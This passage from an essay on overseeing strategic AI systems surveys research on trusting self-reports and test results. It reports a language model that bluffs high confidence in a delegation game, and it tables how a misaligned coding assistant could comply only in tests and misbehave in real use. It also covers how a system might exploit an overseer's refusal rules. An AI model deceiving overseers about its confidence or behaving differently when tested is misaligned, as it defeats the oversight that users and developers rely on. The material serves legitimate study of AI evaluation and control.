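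Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. The model bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent always bluffs. It underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its reputation was. On real multiple-choice maths questions, its average confidence was already 10 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers asked directly, and the game widened the gap to 19 points. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% within it.

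They calculate that a user who believed the model's reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the model bluffed couldn't recover it. A user can also be too sceptical. When every agent was strategic but more than 73% were able, a sophisticated user with mistaken beliefs did worse than the trusting one because she turned down agents worth using. These calculations represent users with formulas and leave out delegating just to learn, which a sensible overseer would sometimes do.

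### Evidence the system cannot influence

An overseer can protect itself by basing its decision on evidence that the system plays no part in producing, such as flaws that an outside party plants and keeps secret from the developer. The system then can't add misses to the record to bring about a refusal or remove them to gain acceptance. However, planted flaws may differ from the flaws in the system's own work, and allowing for 5% unfamiliar mistakes raises the number of clean catches needed from 22 to 52.

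Tests on the system itself are harder to insulate. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, rejects it if it deliberately writes insecure code in any of them, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. A naive analysis gives a misaligned system a fixed 1% chance of doing so each time, and a clean record then practically rules out misalignment. The result changes when the system adapts:

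| Can the system tell tests from real use? | Its best conduct | What the tests achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Complies only in tests | Nothing |
| Never | Misbehaves about once in 1,000 tasks | 63% chance of detection; about 10 bad pieces if undetected |
| Only sometimes, in real use | May comply until it is sure | Possibly nothing, however many tests there are |

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study the favourable case, in which the overseer commits to tests that the system can't distinguish from real work. Such tests screen out some misaligned systems and discipline the others. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes current testing as dependent on the assumption that systems can't make this distinction.

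Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their models for reality. In the favourable case, the company could make the expected harm as small as it liked by running enough tests, but this fails if it can't recognise some kinds of harm. Realistic tests also encourage good behaviour only in a system that gains from being used, because a system that gains from being rejected has no reason to pass.

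### A fallback the system does not prefer

The overseer can change that reason by choosing a different fallback, such as buying audits from a firm with no connection to the developer or returning refused work unpaid. Suppose the system can't distinguish the company's 1,000 tests from real use, and that it gains 1 from each insecure piece and 0 from refusal. If it gains even 0.001 from each secure piece, perfect compliance is its best policy under the formula that Kovařík and colleagues derive, because misbehaviour risks 10,000 such gains. A small preference for being used can therefore have a large effect, provided the company detects every lapse in the tests.

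An independent audit may cost more. If it cost 0.7 per piece instead of 0.6, the overseer would get 0.2 from the fallback instead of 0.3. With a true f of 2%, the overseer would still do better than one permanently limited to the developer's audits, as long as it audited less than 78% of pieces.

This remedy requires the overseer to know what benefits the system, which may be hard to discover. It also does nothing to prevent undeserved trust. The agent in the Confidence Game bluffs because it gains nothing from refusal.

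### Plans fixed in advance

If an overseer reconsiders after every test, any result can reverse its decision. It could instead commit to running 100 tests and accepting the evaluator if it misses at most six bad pieces, which is the maxmin cutoff for 100 tests with s = 2. A single miss then has no effect on its own. An evaluator with an f of 2% would be rejected 0.4% of the time, and one with an f of 1/6 would be accepted 0.1% of the time. But the overseer has to wait for all 100 results. At one test for every ten submissions, that means declining 1,000 pieces and forgoing 655 if f is 2%.

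Maxmin makes such plans hard to keep. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies someone who pays to search for proof of a claim and plans to give up after a certain time. At first, the worst case is that the claim is false and the search is a waste. When the time comes to give up, the worst case is that the claim is true and giving up is a mistake, so the person keeps searching. Someone who foresees this may prevent it by stopping at random, well before a Bayesian would. A developer that sells the fallback would welcome an overseer that keeps testing past its planned stopping time.

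If the developer runs and pays for the tests, it may also abandon them. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, considers a drug company that wants approval more than the regulator does and can quit a trial at any time. When results become so poor that the company would quit, the regulator does better to lower its standard of evidence just enough to keep the trial going, down to a limit, than to keep the standard fixed. It announces this rule in advance and never raises the standard again. But the longer trials end in more wrong approvals.

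In *Designing persuasive experiments*, Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) propose a simpler commitment, in which the regulator requires any experiment to meet a minimum level of expected welfare. The regulator doesn't need to know the experimenter's preferences or costs. But it needs a single prior to calculate expected welfare, and an overseer with only a set of priors doesn't have one.

### Randomised acceptance

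After 22 catches and one miss, the mean of f lies between 0.04 and 0.12, so relying on the evaluator is worth between +0.455 and −0.345. If the overseer accepts passed work on a random 57% of submissions and declines the rest, its largest regret is 0.20, compared with 0.345 if it always relied on the evaluator and 0.455 if it never did. If the true f is 2%, the overseer forgoes 0.28 per piece instead of the 0.655 it would forgo by always declining, and it continues to learn from the work it accepts. However, its worst-case average falls from 0 to −0.20. The overseer also still refuses 43% of the system's work, and the benefit of randomizing disappears if a manager can overrule the draw.

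Randomising can also change what a system proposes. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) gives an example that fits an overseer choosing between two designs. Design A is worth 1 to the proposer and 1/2 to the overseer, and design B is worth 0 to the proposer and 1 to the overseer. The proposer may have only A, or it may have both and hide B. An overseer that always approves A has a regret of 1/2 when B exists, and one that always rejects A has the same regret when A is the only design.

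Suppose the overseer approves A half the time when the proposer submits it alone, and picks each design half the time when the proposer submits both. The proposer then loses nothing by revealing B, and the overseer's regret is 1/4 in either case. Part of the gain comes from being able to choose B instead of rejecting everything. When the proposer can submit only one design, randomising doesn't help in this example, because the proposer gains nothing from B and would never submit it. If B were worth 1/2 to the proposer, approving A half the time would make submitting B just as good for the proposer as submitting A, and the largest regret would again be 1/4.

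The drawback is that the overseer rejects A half the time when it is proposed alone, even though it can see that A is worth having. The overseer must also be able to value a design once it sees it. Guo and Shmaya assume that it can, but an overseer that relies on a doubtful evaluator can't.

### Regret-based rules

An overseer that minimises its maximum regret without randomising also avoids the sudden refusal, because accepting after the one miss has the lower maximum regret. But when accepting and declining are the only options, this rule with s = 2 always agrees with the uniform prior, because it compares the two ends of the interval, whose midpoint is the uniform prior's mean. The overseer avoids exploitable pessimism but becomes as vulnerable to giving undeserved trust as the averaging overseer.

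Over many rounds, the overseer could use a no-regret learning rule, whose average reward approaches that of the best single option in hindsight. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a strategic opponent can always get roughly its Stackelberg value from such a learner, which is what it would get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond. In constant-sum games, the opponent can't get more than this.

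*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that in other games, opponents can gain much more from "mean-based" learners than from learners with no swap regret. Mean-based learners favour whichever option has had the best average payoff so far, and one result shows how a seller can take almost all the value from a buyer who learns this way. Learners with no swap regret couldn't have done much better by replacing one option with another wherever they used it, and they hold the opponent close to its Stackelberg value.

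Learning this way requires the overseer to keep trying both options, so it will sometimes accept work on the recommendation of an evaluator it distrusts. The limit on the opponent may also be weak. A system that gains from refusal could commit to work so poor that the overseer should refuse it, and its Stackelberg value would then be its payoff from refusal in every round.

### Limiting the effect of one observation

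The most direct response to the example, limiting how much one result can change the decision in either direction, spreads the loss over a longer period without reducing it. Suppose the overseer moves its acceptance rate by at most 10 percentage points after each test. After the miss, the rate falls to 90%, then 80%, and so on down to zero, because the maxmin decision remains "decline" until the 11th catch. It then climbs back just as slowly. The refusals total 11 test intervals' worth of work, the same as without the limit.

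Forgiving the first miss reduces the loss. The table shows how often the overseer would accept each kind of evaluator at the 23rd test under two alternative rules, one requiring no misses in the first 22 tests and the other allowing one miss in 23.

| Requirement | If f is 2% | If f is 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 22 tests | 64% | 1.8% |
| At most one miss in 23 tests | 92% | 8.5% |

An overseer that forgives misses wrongly rejects far fewer good evaluators, but it accepts nearly five times as many bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common bad evaluators are and on whether the system gains from refusal or acceptance. If the system gains from refusal, forgiveness removes its easiest way to prolong doubt. If it gains from acceptance, forgiveness lets the agent's reputation survive a failure, and the Confidence Game predicts full bluffing under that condition. An overseer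 that doesn't know which kind of system it faces could forgive misses only on evidence that the system can't influence, where a single miss is more likely to be bad luck.
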